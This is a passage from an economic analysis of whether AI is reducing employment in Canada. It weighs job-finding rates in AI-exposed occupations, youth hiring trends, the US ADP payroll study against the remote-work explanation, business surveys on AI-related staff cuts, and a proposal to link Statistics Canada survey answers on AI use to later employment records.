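| Probability of being unemployed | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Probability that an unemployed person finds a job | −2.2 | −13.9 |
| Probability that an employed person becomes unemployed | 0.0 | 0.1 |

No real job is at either extreme, and the average score in 2025 was 0.29. Between two occupations with scores of 0.2 and 0.5, the gap in job finding would be 0.3 times as large, or about 0.7 points in the earlier period and 4.2 points in 2025.

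Unemployment can rise in this way without any extra layoffs. If a share *s* of employed people become unemployed each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at

*s* / (*s* + *f*).

With *s* at 1% and *f* at 20%, it is 4.8%. If *f* drops to 15% and *s* stays the same, it rises to 6.3%.

This is the clearest Canadian sign of a change for people in exposed occupations, but it does not show when the change happened. The study compares 2025 with the average for 2015 to 2019, so the gap could have opened during the pandemic. The Bank calls the results early signals and lists the pandemic, immigration and changes in global trade as other possible causes.

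The choice of index could also matter, because nurses and teachers are among the least exposed occupations in the Bank's scores, but Mehdi and Frenette put them in a high-exposure group. If hospitals and schools hired as strongly across Canada as they did in Quebec, that hiring would have helped people from low-exposure jobs find work and widened the gap even without AI. The job-finding figures presumably also leave out graduates seeking their first job, because they have no previous occupation to score.

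French data show how hiring can fall while employment holds steady. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist with. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. If a firm hires eight people in a year instead of ten, and eight leave instead of ten, its headcount stays the same but newcomers have two fewer openings.

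### Young people looking for work in Canada

A Statistics Canada study published in autumn 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*StatCan says Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Head Topics reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

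That second finding matters because AI should reduce hiring most in jobs whose tasks it can do. If youth hiring fell by 20% in low-exposure jobs and 25% in exposed ones, AI could explain the extra five points but not the first 20. The comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect on top of the general decline, or a large one in a few occupations.

Research on the wider youth labour market likewise finds causes other than AI. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS), an Ottawa research group, finds that youth unemployment is much more sensitive to the business cycle than unemployment among people of core working age. CSLS (2026) also reports that the economic slowdown alone can't explain how much conditions have worsened for teenagers since mid-2024. There is little reason to attribute the rest to AI, because teenagers often work as cashiers, an occupation that Mehdi and Frenette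 classify as having low exposure to AI.

Youth unemployment has fallen recently, which doesn't fit a simple account in which wider AI use raises it. In *C'est la rentrée!*, a report for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, Gill and Gangopadhyay (2026) give a recent peak of 14.6% in September 2025 and a rate of 12.6% in July 2026. AI use at work almost certainly kept growing over that period. The 2025 average of 13.8% was close to the average for the past 35 years.

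The figures for young university graduates are more worrying. Their unemployment rate in 2025 was about two percentage points above its long-term average and higher than in all but two or so of the years since 1990. For young college graduates, the rate was slightly below its average. If AI is taking over the research, drafting and analysis that junior professionals used to do, university graduates should be the first to suffer. But a slump in professional hiring for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

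Gill and Gangopadhyay also compared industries. Youth employment has recently lagged behind that of prime-age workers in finance and professional services, where AI use is high, although professional services have since improved somewhat. Other industries with high AI use show very different trends. They conclude that there is no direct link between AI adoption and youth employment.

Their city figures support the same conclusion. Between 2011–19 and 2023–25, the youth employment rate fell by 6.4 percentage points in Calgary and 6.2 in Edmonton, but rose by 1.0 in Montréal and 2.0 in Québec City. In both Alberta and Quebec, 21% of workers had used generative AI in 2024–25. Differences in AI use therefore can't explain the gap between these cities, and local conditions must matter a great deal.

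### The American payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly payroll records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. Their August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19%. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, attributes the gap to weaker recruitment rather than mass layoffs.

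The 19% decline is relative to young people's employment in less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of young people's jobs in exposed occupations that disappeared. If their employment in less exposed occupations rose by 10%, for example, their employment in exposed ones would have fallen by about 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89).

The study's main strength is that it controls for shocks to individual firms. Suppose high interest rates lead a company to employ 10% fewer young people in less exposed jobs, while the number in exposed jobs falls by 25%. The method attributes a 10% fall to the company's general troubles and counts only the decline in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, which is 1 − 0.75/0.90, or about 17%. Canadian studies that compare national totals for occupations can't separate out these firm-level shocks.

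Two other results support AI as the explanation. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than those where it assists people, a pattern one would not expect from an ordinary downturn. They also persisted when the economists excluded technology firms, so a bust in that industry cannot be the sole cause.

Controlling for firms does not remove a shock that hits the same occupations at every firm. Remote work could be one such shock, because employers may be reluctant to train beginners they seldom see. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each seemed to predict a fall in early-career hiring. When the researchers considered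 both together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results hold when they exclude jobs that people can do remotely, so the two studies conflict. The disagreement is hard to settle because most jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI. Researchers can tell whether AI matters on its own only by looking at exposed jobs that people must do in a workplace, such as a receptionist's.

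The American result need not contradict Mehdi and Frenette's. If the 19% gap also existed in Canada and people aged 22 to 25 made up 30% of young employees in exposed jobs, the gap among all those aged 15 to 29 would be only about 6%. The Labour Force Survey probably includes around 4,000 employees under 30 in the high-exposure, low-complementarity group each month, which gives a margin of error of about five points on that group's growth alone. So an effect as large as the American one could exist in Canada without being statistically significant.

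### Job losses that people attribute to AI

Unions and businesses sometimes know why a particular job disappeared, which comparing occupations cannot establish. The Canadian Union of Public Employees told a Senate committee in a 5 March submission that it was "already seeing job loss amongst workers in certain sectors and job classifications", according to Western Standard. It said employers had already automated tasks such as menu planning in nursing homes, medical transcription and closed captioning for television.

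These cases are believable, since AI is good at turning speech into text. They are also too small to show up in the studies above. If an occupation of 3,000 people lost half its jobs, total employment would fall by less than 0.01%. The union's evidence shows that some people are losing work, but not how many, or whether AI is creating jobs elsewhere.

Mehdi and Frenette report that in national business surveys, about 6% of businesses using AI said they had reduced employment because of it, both in 2023–24 and in 2024–25. According to Signal49, almost 90% reported no change.

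The share of AI-using businesses that had cut staff because of AI held steady at 6%, but the number of businesses using AI doubled. As a share of all businesses, those that had cut staff because of AI therefore rose from about 0.4% (6% of 6.1%) to 0.7% (6% of 12.2%). If the rate among AI users was still 6% in spring 2026, when 19.2% of businesses used AI, the share of all businesses would be about 1.2%.

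These are shares of businesses, not of jobs, and the number of people displaced is unknown. The answers also exclude indirect effects, such as a translation agency that closes because its clients now use ChatGPT. A manager who didn't replace a retiree may not count that as reducing employment, although it leaves one fewer job for a graduate to apply for. Signal49 describes layoffs from AI as "largely non-existent" in Canada, but its research found that employers were more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI.

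### What linked records would add

The occupation studies all infer AI's effects from what a job involves, because they lack data on who uses the tools. Statistics Canada now has that data for the workers who answered in March 2026. By linking their answers to later employment data, it could compare users and non-users of the same age and occupation to see who kept their job, who changed employers and whose pay rose.

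The Labour Force Survey alone could provide the first results, because households that received the AI questions stayed in it for another one to four months. Linking their answers to tax records could extend the follow-up to several years. Humlum and Vestergaard already have linked records of this kind for Denmark. Mehdi and Frenette cite Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 work among studies that find similar employment trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

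Such a study would be quite precise for the workforce as a whole. If about 40,000 workers answered and 5% of non-users lost their job within a year, the study could detect a difference in job loss of roughly 0.6 percentage points between users and non-users, even allowing for the survey's design. Among workers under 30 in exposed jobs, the smallest detectable difference would be closer to two percentage points.

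However, users and non-users differ in other ways. People who take up new tools early may be the ones an employer would keep anyway, which would make AI look protective. Linked records for individuals would also not show when one worker's AI use harms another. If an accountant uses AI to do the work of two people, she keeps her job and her colleague, who may never have used it, loses his. The records would show that users were safer than non-users, although AI had eliminated a job. A graduate whom the firm never hired would not appear in the comparison, so the agency would also need to track how many people each employer hires.
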